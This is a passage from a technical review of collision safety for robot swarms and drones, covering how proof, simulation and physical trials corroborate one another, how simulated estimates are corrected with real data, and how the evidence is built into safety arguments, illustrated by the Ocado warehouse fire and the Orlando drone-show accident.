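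The size of the boxes sets an even lower limit. Hovering drones need to be 15 m apart to avoid false alarms, so only about 34 fit at one height over the 7,800 m² test area, and fewer if they are moving. Using several heights would make room for more, but the limits of 630 and 3,968 matter little in practice until the boxes are smaller and the radios better.

### Is the method "sound"?

Phillips and colleagues conclude that their timing analysis and the perfect detection record "indicate that this is a sound method for assured swarm safety". "Sound" could just mean that the method works well, but it has a stricter meaning in formal verification. Tran and colleagues call their algorithm sound because the reachable set contains every path the drone could take, so a verdict of "no collision" is correct whenever the model and the error limits are.

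The outdoor version does not meet that standard. A drone flying east at top speed broadcasts a box that extends 7.5 m to the north. The box is supposed to be valid for 4 s, but if the drone turns north with an acceleration of 5 m/s², it leaves the box after 1.7 s. Its next broadcast shows the turn, but if the next two messages to a neighbour are both lost, the neighbour is still relying on the old box when the drone leaves it. The chance of losing both is 16% if losses are independent.

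The paper is unclear about whether the model includes acceleration. The printed equation does not, but the next sentence mentions acceleration measurements. The flight program may well have used them, because with constant velocity a single step would give the exact box and further rounds would not improve it. Including the drone's current acceleration would make the box better, but the box would still not account for a turn that had not yet begun. The original algorithm has a milder version of this weakness, because it predicts 2 s ahead using the drone's current command, which the controller replaces every 0.2 s.

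Two other changes weaken the guarantee. Tran and colleagues require a minimum distance between the two reachable sets, while the outdoor version only checks that the boxes do not overlap. Each box describes the position of a single point on a drone, so the propellers of two drones could collide when their boxes are very close but do not overlap. The outdoor version also triggers the brakes only when it detects an overlap, so a drone that receives no messages keeps flying, even though Phillips and colleagues accept that its safety is then uncertain at best.

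The team could fix these gaps by adding an acceleration limit to the motion model, a separation margin to the overlap test, and a rule that a drone slows down when it has not received a message from a neighbour for too long. Each change would cause more false alarms, and larger boxes would spread the drones out even more.

The flights are good evidence that when a ground station sends these drones from a slow formation to a single point, they detect the danger and stop, even on a network that loses 40% of its messages. That is a realistic failure, and few teams have tested anything like it outdoors. But the flights covered only one kind of encounter, and all the drones ran the same working software. The team mentions gusts but gives no wind speeds. More rendezvous flights would lower the bound for that encounter, but they would not show what happens when two drones cross at full speed, when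 one turns late, or when a radio sends nothing for five seconds. The team could test all three safely with two drones at different heights.

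## Comparing and combining results from different methods

In the drone study, the simulator delivered every message promptly, but the radios on the real drones lost about 40% of their messages. Developers who test a swarm in several ways need a procedure for dealing with such differences. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) proposes corroboration, in which developers check the same requirement by proof, simulation and experiment. If the results conflict, they correct whichever of the model, test or requirement is wrong and check again.

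### The handover robot

Webster and colleagues tried this on BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, touching it and pulling on it. At least 95% of handovers had to succeed for factory use, and at least 60% for research.

| Evidence, in the order the team produced it | Success rate |
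|---|---|
| Model checking | Almost 100% |
| 100 simulated handovers | 80% |
| 100 real handovers to ten volunteers | 88% |
| 500 simulated handovers, after tuning the simulator | 87.8% |
| Model checking, after changing the model | 88.0% |

The first two results conflicted because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, which could not happen in the formal model. Before recruiting volunteers, the team had the real robot grasp and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg three times, so the simulator's 20% drop rate was far too high.

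The simulated success rate of 80% and the real rate of 88% look like a milder conflict. With 100 handovers each, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the true rates were equal. But the simulated robot failed by dropping the leg, while 10 of the 12 real failures were sensor errors. Developers who compared only the success rates could have accepted a simulator that was wrong about the cause of nearly every real failure.

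The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team tuned the simulator to the results of the volunteer trials and put the measured failure rates into the formal model. The model's final answer is simply the product of four success rates:

$$0.980 \times 0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.998 = 0.880$$

The first three, for the grip and two of the sensors, come from the volunteer trials, and the fourth comes from the simulator. The match shows that the listed causes account for the overall failure rate, but it doesn't independently confirm the 88%. Webster and colleagues give the average of the three methods as 87.9% ± 0.1%. That range describes how closely the methods agree. The 95% confidence interval for 88 successes in 100 trials is much wider, roughly 80% to 93%.

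The team learned more where the methods' results conflicted. In the original model, each sensor could retry until it got the right answer, which hid almost all sensor failures. One of the 500 later simulations crashed because the control code could not handle a delay in motion planning. If the real robot has the same fault at the same rate, there is an 82% chance that 100 real handovers would not reveal it.

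Another conflict came from the wording of the requirement that the robot hand over the leg whenever the person was ready. The robot did so in all 446 simulated cases but only 88 of 98 real ones. The simulation's checking program counted a person as ready when the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could never count as a violation. In the real trials, people judged readiness by watching.

### What agreement and conflict can mean

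Webster and colleagues list three sources of conflict: an inaccurate model of the system, a badly translated requirement, and errors in the software tools. For a requirement that robots keep their separation, the possible patterns are:

| Proof | Simulation | Physical trials | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The requirement holds in the tested conditions, or the methods share an error | Look for shared models, code and definitions |
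| Pass | Pass | Fail | Both models leave out an effect such as wheel slip, or the tracking is wrong | Check the tracking, then recreate the run in simulation |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The proof's model is too simple, the simulator has a fault, or there were too few trials | Stage the simulated failure with real robots |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The proof concerns the wrong property or leaves something out | Compare the proof's model with the failed runs |
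| Fail | Pass | Pass | The counterexample is rare, or impossible for real robots | Start a simulation from the counterexample |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The simulator is too optimistic, or its runs never reached the dangerous situation | Start a simulation from the failed trial |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | The failure is real but rare, or both models are too pessimistic | Stage the failure with real robots |
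| Fail | Fail | Fail | The controller is unsafe, or the required separation is larger than necessary | Check the requirement, then change the controller |

A runtime monitor adds evidence once the swarm is in operation. If it reports a violation after the swarm has passed all the other checks, the robots may have left their operating domain or met in a way that nobody tested.

Some apparent conflicts between simulation and physical trials are due to chance. If the simulated collision rate is 1% per trial, 30 physical trials without a collision are compatible with it, because that result has a 74% chance of occurring at that rate. Two collisions in 30 trials would be a real conflict with a simulated rate of 0.1%, which would produce that result only about once in 2,300 sets of 30 trials.

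If developers run out of time to explain a conflict between results, Webster and colleagues suggest claiming only what all the results support. For example, if three methods give reliabilities of 92%, 98% and 93%, the developers can claim at least 92%. This is risky because each figure is an estimate with error, so even the lowest can be too high. If the 92% came from 100 trials, the true value could easily be 86%. The gap between 92% and 98% may also mean that one of the models is wrong, and taking the minimum doesn't correct it.

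Agreement between methods matters less when one of them detects a collision than when none does, because a single confirmed collision between real robots outweighs any proof or simulation that showed none.

### The Bristol cloakroom study

Abeywickrama and colleagues applied corroboration to the swarm of five cloakroom robots described earlier. Their main requirement was that the robots must not block a fire exit. They marked out a red zone in one corner, 85 cm by 185 cm, which no robot may enter. A 50 cm wide amber zone surrounds it and may hold only one robot at a time.

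The team tested this with 1,000 low-fidelity simulations, ten high-fidelity simulations and five physical trials, each lasting 200 s. They also built probabilistic models from the simulation data and checked about 55 properties with PRISM, the model checker that Webster and colleagues had used. To build each model, they averaged the runs, kept one time step per second, and sorted the probability of each robot state into five levels.

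Robots entered the red zone at every level of testing:

| Average time in a 200 s run | High-fidelity simulation | Real robots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s | 1.6 |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s | 4.0 |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s | 2.6 |

A robot is in the red zone for 14 of the 200 time steps in the model built from low-fidelity data, and for 46 in the model built from high-fidelity data. The second figure equals the simulation's average in seconds. The violation was worse in more realistic tests, so a developer who relied on the low-fidelity simulator would have underestimated it about fivefold.

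The methods all show that the requirement fails. This was predictable, because the robots wander at random and nothing in their controller keeps them away from the exit. The red zone covers 11.5% of the floor. If five robots were scattered evenly at random, at least one would be in the zone 46% of the time, or 91 s out of 200. This crude estimate ignores that the robots start on the other side of the room, but it is closer to the real 73 s than the high-fidelity simulation is. The team proposes putting a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and changing the robots' design so that they avoid it.

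The amber figures are also inconsistent. According to the paper, a robot in the red zone counts against the amber limit too. The two amber times should therefore add up to at least the red time, but in the high-fidelity simulation they total 42 s, while the red time is 46 s. Either the analysis did not follow that rule, or it added up the red-zone time of each robot separately. The large gap between simulation and reality would probably remain after a correction, although chance can strongly affect the results of only five trials of a random process.

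The study tested whether robots entered a zone and how crowded it became, but did not measure collisions. Crowding matters for collisions, though, and the simulation underestimated the time robots spent together in the amber zone by a factor of four. A collision rate from the same simulator could well be too low, at least there.

The processed data from the physical trials cannot show that the robots avoided collisions. The data contain only one position per second for each robot, so two robots each driving at 0.5 m/s could come 0.5 m closer together between samples than the recorded positions show. The cameras also lost sight of robots for up to 22.8 s at a time, long enough for a robot at that speed to cross the room three times. Not counting gaps of under a second, positions were available 79% to 90% of the time.

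The gaps in tracking also tended to come when contact was most likely, because the cameras could lose a robot when it was underneath a carrier, which is when it needs the most room. The team has published the original data, at about 100 samples a second, so somebody could still calculate the separations outside the gaps. A future trial could cover the gaps too by putting markers on the carriers.

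The finding that robots were more often avoiding obstacles than working comes only from the low-fidelity simulation. The physical trials did not test it, and it depends heavily on the distance at which a simulated robot starts avoiding an obstacle. The robots' laser sensors reach 3 m in a room 3.7 m wide, so at full range there would nearly always be something to avoid. The team plans to add random time limits to avoidance so that robots do not get stuck in it.

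Building the models also exposed a gap in the design. The low-fidelity simulation originally had no drop-off state, and robots went straight from picking up a carrier to searching for the next one. The designers added the state after the verification engineers pointed this out.

### When methods share a mistake

Agreement between methods raises confidence only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each method has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe controller. If their errors are independent, two methods will both pass it 1% of the time, and three methods 0.1%. Now suppose a shared mistake makes every method pass it 5% of the time, and the rest of each method's errors are still independent. Two methods will both pass it 5.3% of the time, and three methods 5.0%, so adding the third method barely reduces the risk.

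The most obvious mistake that different methods can share is a wrong requirement. If developers adopted the 55 mm collision limit from the SkySim study, two drones' propellers could overlap without violating the requirement in a proof, a simulation or a flight test. The methods can also share a faulty motion model. If a proof, a simulator and a predictive monitor all use a model in which drones never accelerate at more than 2 m/s², none of them will predict a collision caused by a gust that pushes a drone past that limit. A physical trial could reveal the error, but only if the wind were strong enough during the trial.

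Running the robots' own software in the simulator is useful because it can reveal programming errors before anyone risks a real robot. Using the same program to check for collisions in both simulations and trials is more dangerous. If it calculates the separation between robots but skips any moment with a missing position, it can miss collisions in both.

The cloakroom study's levels overlap in several ways:

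| Level | Controller | Source of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity simulation | A different implementation | The simulator |
| High-fidelity simulation | The real robots' code | The simulator |
| Probabilistic models | None, only averaged results | Both simulations |
| Physical trials | The real robots' code | External cameras |

The probabilistic models could hardly have contradicted the simulations, because they were built from simulation data. If a simulator never produces a certain kind of collision, a model built from its output won't contain one either, however thoroughly PRISM searches the model. The external cameras are the most independent part of the study. Every level of the study uses the same zone boundaries, so a mistake in measuring the exit would have affected all the results.

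Webster and colleagues point out that model checking and testing on the same formal model can be affected by the same modelling errors. They cite a team that avoided this by writing its simulator and its formal model separately. Developers can also introduce a known fault by turning off the robots' collision avoidance, then run the usual tests to see whether every method reports a failure. If a method reports no failure, its scenarios or its checking program contain a fault. This check cannot reveal an effect that is missing from all the models.

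Agreement between simulation and reality on one measure does not guarantee agreement on another. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot arm may place objects as accurately in reality as in simulation and still exceed its force limits. Similarly, a simulator may correctly predict how many carriers a swarm delivers but not how close the robots come to one another.

### Correcting a simulated average

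Developers can use real trials to correct simulated results as well as to check them. They run $n$ scenarios both in simulation and on real robots, with the same starting positions, commands and faults. They run another $N$ scenarios in simulation only. If $f$ is a simulated result and $y$ a real one, the corrected average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

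Prediction-powered inference estimates the real-world average by adding the average difference between reality and simulation to the simulated average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied this technique to robot arms. The estimate has no systematic error, however wrong the simulator is, provided that the scenarios used for each average are a random sample from the conditions of interest.

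When the two sets are independent, the variance is the sum of two parts, as Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, show:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{y-f}^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the simulated results and $\sigma_{y-f}$ that of the differences.

Suppose that in 1,000 simulated runs, the smallest separation between two robots' centres averages 0.50 m, with a standard deviation of 0.15 m. In ten paired runs, the real separation is 0.12 m smaller on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The corrected average is 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38 m, and its standard error is

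$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{1000} + \frac{0.10^2}{10}} \approx 0.032 \text{ m}$$

With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.45 m. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the pairs, so running a million simulations instead of 1,000 would leave the standard error at 0.032 m.

If the real separations also have a standard deviation of 0.15 m, ten real trials without simulation would give a standard error of 0.047 m. Reducing it to 0.032 m would take about 22 real trials. The correction therefore avoids the need for about 12 real trials, but only because the differences vary less than the real results do. With a poor simulator, the differences can vary more than the real results, and the developers would then do better to ignore the simulation.

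The method of control variates reduces that risk by giving the simulated results a weight. With the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the real results and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results in the pairs. A correlation of 0.9 can reduce the variance by up to 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 by no more than 25%. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, tested this method on cars and a four-legged robot. Their results and those of Badithela and colleagues show how much depends on the correlation:

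| Measure | Pairs | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | Variance 83% lower |
| Robot arm's score at moving objects, first controller | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials saved |
| Same task, second controller | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials saved |
| Second controller, easier starting positions only | 60 | −0.05 | None |
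| Four-legged robot's speed error | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

The car result is the most relevant to swarms because it concerns distance. Obtaining it took 138 real drives, compared with the 807 that the ordinary method would have needed. However, the simulator reconstructed each scene from a recording of the real drive, which helps explain the unusually high correlation.

For the four-legged robot, *Sim2Val* trained a small program to predict the real error from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The paper reports that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but this figure leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. The variance fell by only about 6%, which is equivalent to about 6% more tests.

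Correlations between simulated and real runs may also be low for a swarm. Each cloakroom robot chooses new headings at random, so two runs from the same starting positions have little in common after a few seconds. Badithela and colleagues had a similar problem with a controller that uses random numbers. They gave the real and simulated controllers the same random seed, and compared each real trial with the average of 20 simulations from slightly different starting positions. Swarm developers can do the same. They can also keep paired runs short, because a 5 s head-on encounter is much easier to reproduce than 200 s of wandering.

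With few pairs, the calculated interval can also be too narrow. Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from control variates could become less reliable as they added simulations. They recommend a method that is valid for any number of pairs if the results lie within known limits. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that, with small samples, intervals from one common form of prediction-powered inference contained the true value less often than those from the ordinary method.

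### Collisions that never occur in the pairs

Developers cannot tell how often robots touch from the average smallest separation alone, even if they know that it is 0.38 m. Suppose that robots touch at 0.25 m and that the smallest separations across runs follow a normal distribution. About 0.5% of runs end in contact if the standard deviation is 0.05 m, and about 19% do if it is 0.15 m. *Sim2Val* covers only averages and leaves rare, severe outcomes to future work.

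Correcting the collision rate directly can understate the uncertainty when collisions are rare. Each run scores 1 if there is a collision and 0 if there isn't. Suppose that five of the 1,000 simulated runs end in a collision and that none of the ten pairs includes a collision, in simulation or reality. Every difference is then zero, so the correction and its estimated variance are also zero. The formula gives a collision rate of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.2%.

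That precision is false, because ten real trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%, as the section on physical trials showed. If the simulator leaves out wheel slip, and wheel slip causes a collision in 5% of real runs, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten pairs will include such a collision. The formula can correct only the errors that show up in the pairs. If an error doesn't show up, the formula gives the same result as if the error didn't exist.

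Even thousands of paired trials may not be enough to give reliable intervals when collisions are rare. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of fraudulent card payments in a set of 142,404, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. They used the true answer for 2.5% of the payments, roughly 3,560, and a program's predictions for the rest. When they chose the 2.5% at random, intervals meant to contain the true share 95% of the time did so 92% of the time. When a program chose them, this fell to between 63% and 82%, depending on the method. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples which miss certain rare frauds underestimate both the share and its uncertainty. A swarm that has a collision in 0.16% of its runs would present the same difficulty, and running 3,560 paired trials would take far longer than checking 3,560 payments.

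Developers can learn more from pairs of simulated and physical runs by looking at the worst difference instead of the average. If the pairs are a random sample, the next one has at most a 1 in 11 chance of being worse than the worst of the first ten. If robots collide at separations below 0.25 m, and the real robots came 0.30 m closer than the simulated ones in the worst pair, developers can treat any simulated run with a separation below 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 m as a possible collision. They need 99 pairs to reduce the chance of a worse difference to at most 1 in 100.

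*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit on the gap between simulation and reality for every state of the system, which holds with a stated probability. This limit suits a collision requirement better than a corrected average does, because robots must avoid collisions at every moment of a run. The simulated margin still has to exceed the gap. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) shows for its own test that a larger gap or a smaller simulated margin increases the amount of real data developers may need, and that no amount of data can certify an unsafe controller.

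### Feeding results from one method into another

Each method can also supply the others with new tests. Suppose that a monitor in the cloakroom records two robots passing with their centres 0.31 m apart, just after one of them lost radio contact for two seconds. The developers can use the log as follows:

1. Extract the ten seconds before the near miss, including every robot's position, speed and load, and the arrival time of each message.
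2. Recreate the event in simulation and check that the robots come about as close as they really did.
3. Vary the speeds, positions and length of the radio failure to see when the near miss becomes a collision.
4. Stage the worst cases with real robots at reduced speed.
5. Change the controller, then add the scenario to all later tests.

Step 2 fails if the simulated robots stay 0.50 m apart. In that case the simulator is missing something, and the developers should find it before relying on step 3. The *Sim2Val* paper describes several ways to replay a log, from feeding the recorded scene to a controller to simulating other road users who react. Replaying a swarm's log requires simulated robots that react, because a change in one robot's path alters its neighbours' paths.

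In the handover study, grip failures in simulation led Webster and colleagues to carry out the 100 real grasps. They also adjusted the simulator to match the real trials. They found in their logs that the tracking system sometimes lost the leg, so they made the simulated tracker lose it in 3.1% of readings. They also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 N to 1 N by trial and error, until about as many handovers failed in simulation as in reality. The second change is less convincing because the logs did not record how hard the volunteers pulled, and a simulator tuned this way may match the real failure rate without reproducing the causes of failure.

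Developers can guard against this by setting aside some physical trials when they tune the simulator. With 30 trials, they might use 20 to tune the simulator and the other 10 to test its predictions. For the outdoor drones, they could put the message delays and losses recorded on some flights into the simulator, then compare its predictions with the remaining flights.

Searching in simulation can show where real trials would be most informative. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a search for the conditions in which robot arms begin to fail at picking up and placing objects. It cautions that the boundaries it finds apply only to the simulator until real tests confirm them, and cites earlier work suggesting that simulators are better at identifying which conditions cause failure than at finding the exact threshold. So if simulated robots start to collide when messages are 0.25 s late, developers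 should test real robots with both shorter and longer delays. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to use the results so far to choose each real trial, with a budget of 100 trials.

The paired correction assumes a random sample, so it should not include scenarios chosen for being dangerous. Suppose the developers add five recorded near misses to the ten random pairs, and the real robots in them came 0.25 m closer to each other than the simulated ones. The average difference changes from −0.12 to −0.16 m, and the corrected separation falls from 0.38 to 0.34 m, only because the developers picked bad cases. Overestimating the separation is more dangerous, and this can happen if they repeat the worst simulated runs with real robots. The real robots will often stay farther apart, because the simulated runs were partly bad luck. Wu and colleagues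 correct for selection by giving more weight to cases that had a small chance of being chosen, but this works only if developers choose at random with known probabilities.

When the controller changes, the old pairs no longer describe the swarm. The method in *X4Val* can still use them, and data from other sites, to train a program that predicts real results. It then corrects the predictions with new trials of the current controller. In tests on driving and robot arms, this reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. Developers save some trials but still need to run new ones after each change, in the conditions where the swarm will work.

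## Turning the evidence into a safety argument

Simulations, trials and monitor logs each support a claim only for the conditions they covered. A safety argument (also called a safety case) is a structured document that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition that requires the case to be convincing for one stated use in one stated environment.

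Developers start with the safety claim and the operating domain in which it should hold. They split the claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test or an analysis to support. Then they attach the evidence to each sub-claim and write down the assumptions it depends on.

### An argument for one warehouse

Suppose 20 of the cloakroom robots move stock in a fenced area of a warehouse measuring 20 m by 20 m. The developers claim that the robots do not collide harmfully, meaning that there is no more than one contact per 1,000 robot-hours at a closing speed above 0.5 m/s. The operating domain is a flat, dry floor with nobody inside the fence. At most 20 robots drive at up to 0.5 m/s with loads of up to 2 kg, and no more than one has a fault at any time.

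| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Contact at or below 0.5 m/s does no harm | Physical trials in which loaded robots bump at that speed | Loads in service are no more fragile |
| The controller avoids harmful contact when nothing is broken | Simulation of many layouts, then forced encounters between real robots | The tests include the encounters that occur in the warehouse |
| It still does so when one robot loses its radio or a wheel | Fault injection in simulation, then physical trials of the worst cases | Real faults resemble the injected ones |
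| If the controller fails, the monitor stops the robots in time | Physical trials with avoidance switched off, and logs of delays | **Weakest link:** whatever misleads the controller does not also mislead the monitor |
| The robots stop if they leave the operating domain | Trials in which testers open the gate or add a 21st robot | The monitor can detect every condition |

Some arithmetic shows why the fourth assumption matters so much. If the swarm has ten close encounters per robot-hour, it has 10,000 in 1,000 robot-hours, so at most one encounter in 10,000 may end in harmful contact. Three hundred clean forced encounters give an upper bound of 1%, which is 100 times too high. If the monitor also succeeds in 300 trials with avoidance switched off, the bound on its failure probability is 1% too, and 1% of 1% is one in 10,000. (The confidence that both bounds hold is at least 90%, not 95%.)

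That multiplication is valid only if the two kinds of failure are independent. If one controller failure in ten comes from a wrong position estimate that the monitor also uses, the bound rises to about 11 harmful contacts per 1,000 robot-hours. Giving the monitor its own position sensor would make such shared failures less likely.

The developers could also avoid the multiplication by running the whole swarm behind the fence, with an impact recorder on every robot. By the $3/t$ rule, they need 3,000 robot-hours without a harmful contact. Twenty robots would reach that in 150 hours, or about 19 eight-hour shifts, which seems practical. The result would apply only to the layout and workload of those shifts.

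### Two accidents that test the argument

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid of Ocado's automated grocery warehouse at Erith in London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire that followed to this collision. Nobody was hurt and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, but around 800 staff had to leave. London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021) reports that about 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control.

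Ocado's robots run under central control, so they are not a swarm, but the accident is relevant to the warehouse argument. Ocado Group does not explain why the robots collided, how fast they were moving or how the collision started a fire. Without the speed, nobody can tell whether the contact would have counted as harmful under a 0.5 m/s limit. The low-speed trials should therefore include checks for damage to batteries and wiring. The company also says that fire protection measures contained the fire, and that it introduced many of them after a safety review in 2019. The warehouse argument needs an additional sub-claim about limiting the damage after a collision.

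The second accident happened on 21 December 2024, at a 500-drone light show over Lake Eola in Orlando. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery, according to DroneDJ's *Misaligned drones, tech failures* (2025). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes drones rising in uneven layers and then colliding as they moved to their first positions.

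According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the board has since found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the launch site. The centre was about 5 m off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. The heading was also wrong by about 7°, which moved the show some 18 m closer to the spectators. Sky Elements, the operator, had reduced its geofence buffer from 5 m to 1 m twelve days earlier, but the pilot had not changed it on the laptop. The company had no formal process for a second person to check these settings.

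WDBO also reports that only 498 of the 500 drones received an adjustment to the show's centre. The crew removed two drones before take-off, but it is unclear from either account whether these were the two that missed the adjustment. If they were, the missed adjustment did not affect the flight.

A simulation of the show with the correct settings could have passed every test. The warehouse argument has the same gap, because it has no sub-claim that the robots on the floor have the software and settings that the developers tested. An automatic check before each start could support such a sub-claim. Comparing the robots only with one another isn't enough, since they could all share a wrong setting. In Orlando, somebody also needed to compare the programmed centre with the measured launch position.

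After the collisions, the pilot let the remaining drones finish because he judged that pausing the show and recovering them in mid-air would be more dangerous. They landed without further incident. Developers who plan to stop a whole swarm in an emergency should test the stop with the whole swarm in the air.

### The six AERoS stages

AERoS is the process that Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted for swarms from guidance on machine learning. Each of its six stages adds a part of the safety argument. For collisions, they work as follows:

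1. **Scoping.** Developers identify the hazards and describe the surroundings, the sensors, the messages, the number of robots and their top speed. They then write safety requirements for the swarm as a whole.
2. **Safety requirements.** They set collision limits for faultless operation, tolerable faults and the worst case. They check the limits by expert review and simulation.
3. **Data.** They decide which conditions the tests must include and what to measure, such as collision force.
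4. **Behaviour design.** They choose rules for the individual robots that should meet the limits. A lower top speed or an extra sensor may be enough.
5. **Verification.** They choose a method for each requirement. Simulation or physical trials suit motor faults, because the physics of a faulty wheel is hard to put into a formal model. Corroboration, which Abeywickrama and colleagues later applied to the cloakroom, also belongs here.
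6. **Deployment.** They record the differences they expect between testing and real use, then test the complete swarm in realistic scenarios, with a way to shut all of it down.

One of the example requirements, a speed limit, would support the safety argument more than many avoidance tests would. Robots must stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a member of the public. Two robots that obey this limit approach each other at less than 0.5 m/s, so they cannot have a high-impact collision. One visitor in the middle of the 3.7 m cloakroom would slow every robot in it, because the corners are only 2.6 m away.

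But the robots need people's locations, so Abeywickrama and colleagues require people to carry devices that report where they are. This is the only requirement that the team did not validate in simulation. The speed limit also has no effect when there are no people in the room.

Another weakness is that the data stage requires equal numbers of simulations in every test environment, so the results do not give a collision rate for ordinary operation. The paper does not include a worked example of the whole process. The six stages end before the swarm enters service, so developers have to add the evidence from runtime monitoring themselves.

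### What SACE 1.1 asks for

SACE applies to autonomous systems in general. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage of the 2022 edition. Hawkins and colleagues divide the top-level claim into one part for operation inside the operating domain and one for operation outside it.

Developers must describe the domain in enough detail to include anything that could affect safety. For an office robot, "doors" is too vague because a laser sensor may not detect a translucent one. A warehouse team would similarly have to list stock wrapped in clear plastic. The team must also validate its list of operating scenarios, for example by comparing it with records from real operation.

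For verification, developers choose testing, formal verification or both, and justify the choice. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods cautiously and alongside testing. The test cases must cover each safety requirement, combinations of conditions, the operating scenarios, and rare but dangerous events. Developers must also explain why the test platform and surroundings represent the real ones. The simulator for the eight outdoor drones would not have met this requirement for any claim about radio delays, because it delivered every message promptly.

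The system must recognise when it has left the domain and follow a strategy that minimises risk. Sensors are inexact, so the system may need a margin. For example, a drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. The system may also need to wait before it resumes work, so that it does not keep switching between modes at the boundary.

Handing control to a person is often too slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car. In that time, the gap between two warehouse robots closing at 1 m/s would shrink by 35 m, which is more than the diagonal of their fenced area.

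A swarm has limits that no single robot can check, such as the limit on the total number of robots. With 20 robots on 400 m², a circle of 3 m radius contains 1.4 robots on average. A robot could stop when it detects many more than that within its 3 m sensor range, but it would also stop at a busy loading point even when the total was within the limit. A central count at the gate would work better.

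SACE covers the assurance of one autonomous system before deployment. It considers that system's interactions with others, but does not explicitly deal with the extra risks of several systems working together. A team developing a swarm could use SACE for the operating domain and its boundary, and AERoS for requirements on the group.

### The Bristol checklist

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, propose ten questions for engineers to answer before deployment. Four concern ethics, law, the analysis of failures and the user's ability to intervene. The other six cover physical harm, harmful behaviour and security, first for individual robots and then for the swarm. Considering both levels is useful because the answers can differ. In their example of 100 floating robots that monitor pollution, each robot is too small to damage a boat, but the swarm might damage one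 if all the robots gathered in one place.

The checklist has no numerical limits and does not specify how much evidence is enough. Its main contributions to a collision argument concern recording and security. Hunt and Hauert suggest keeping short-term recordings of what the robots sensed, communicated and did, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that engineers can reconstruct a failure. They also ask whether an attacker could add robots that send false readings. In the warehouse, false positions could cause the controller and the monitor to fail together, which is the weakest point. The developers should add a sub-claim that the robots reject messages from outsiders.

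### Standards and flight rules

In 2023, Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote that existing robot standards deal with individual robots and do not cover safety properties that emerge from a swarm. Their examples include ISO 13482 for service robots, and ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 for industrial robots. The second part of ISO 10218 does cover complete installations that can contain several robots. Their main point still holds for these standards, because an integrator plans such an installation in advance, whereas robots in a swarm choose their own routes.

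Their examples leave out ISO 3691-4, which is closer to the warehouse case. It covers driverless industrial trucks and their control, guidance and power supply, and much of it concerns detecting people and stopping for them. Tests of detection and stopping can support a sub-claim about braking, but they would not show how often 20 trucks that choose their own routes hit one another.

ASTM F3269 describes runtime assurance for aircraft. A monitor observes a complex function that developers cannot fully verify, and switches to a simpler, trusted one when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. The eight outdoor drones used a similar arrangement, with braking as the simpler function. Evidence that the switch works on one drone supports the sub-claim about the monitor, but eight drones that all switch correctly could still get in one another's way when they brake.

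At the time of the Orlando show, the US rules for small drones (Part 107) prohibited one person from flying several drones at once unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted a waiver. An applicant had to satisfy the FAA that the flight would be safe under the waiver's conditions, but the rules did not specify a number of trials or a maximum collision rate. According to the NTSB, the show flew under Part 107 and an FAA waiver, but this approval could not guarantee that the crew entered the right settings on the night.

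### Which evidence survives a change

Hawkins and colleagues require the test platform to represent the real system. Developers can use this requirement to decide which tests to repeat after a change. A test's evidence is no longer valid if the change affects something the test depended on.

| Change | Evidence to replace | Evidence that can remain |
|---|---|---|
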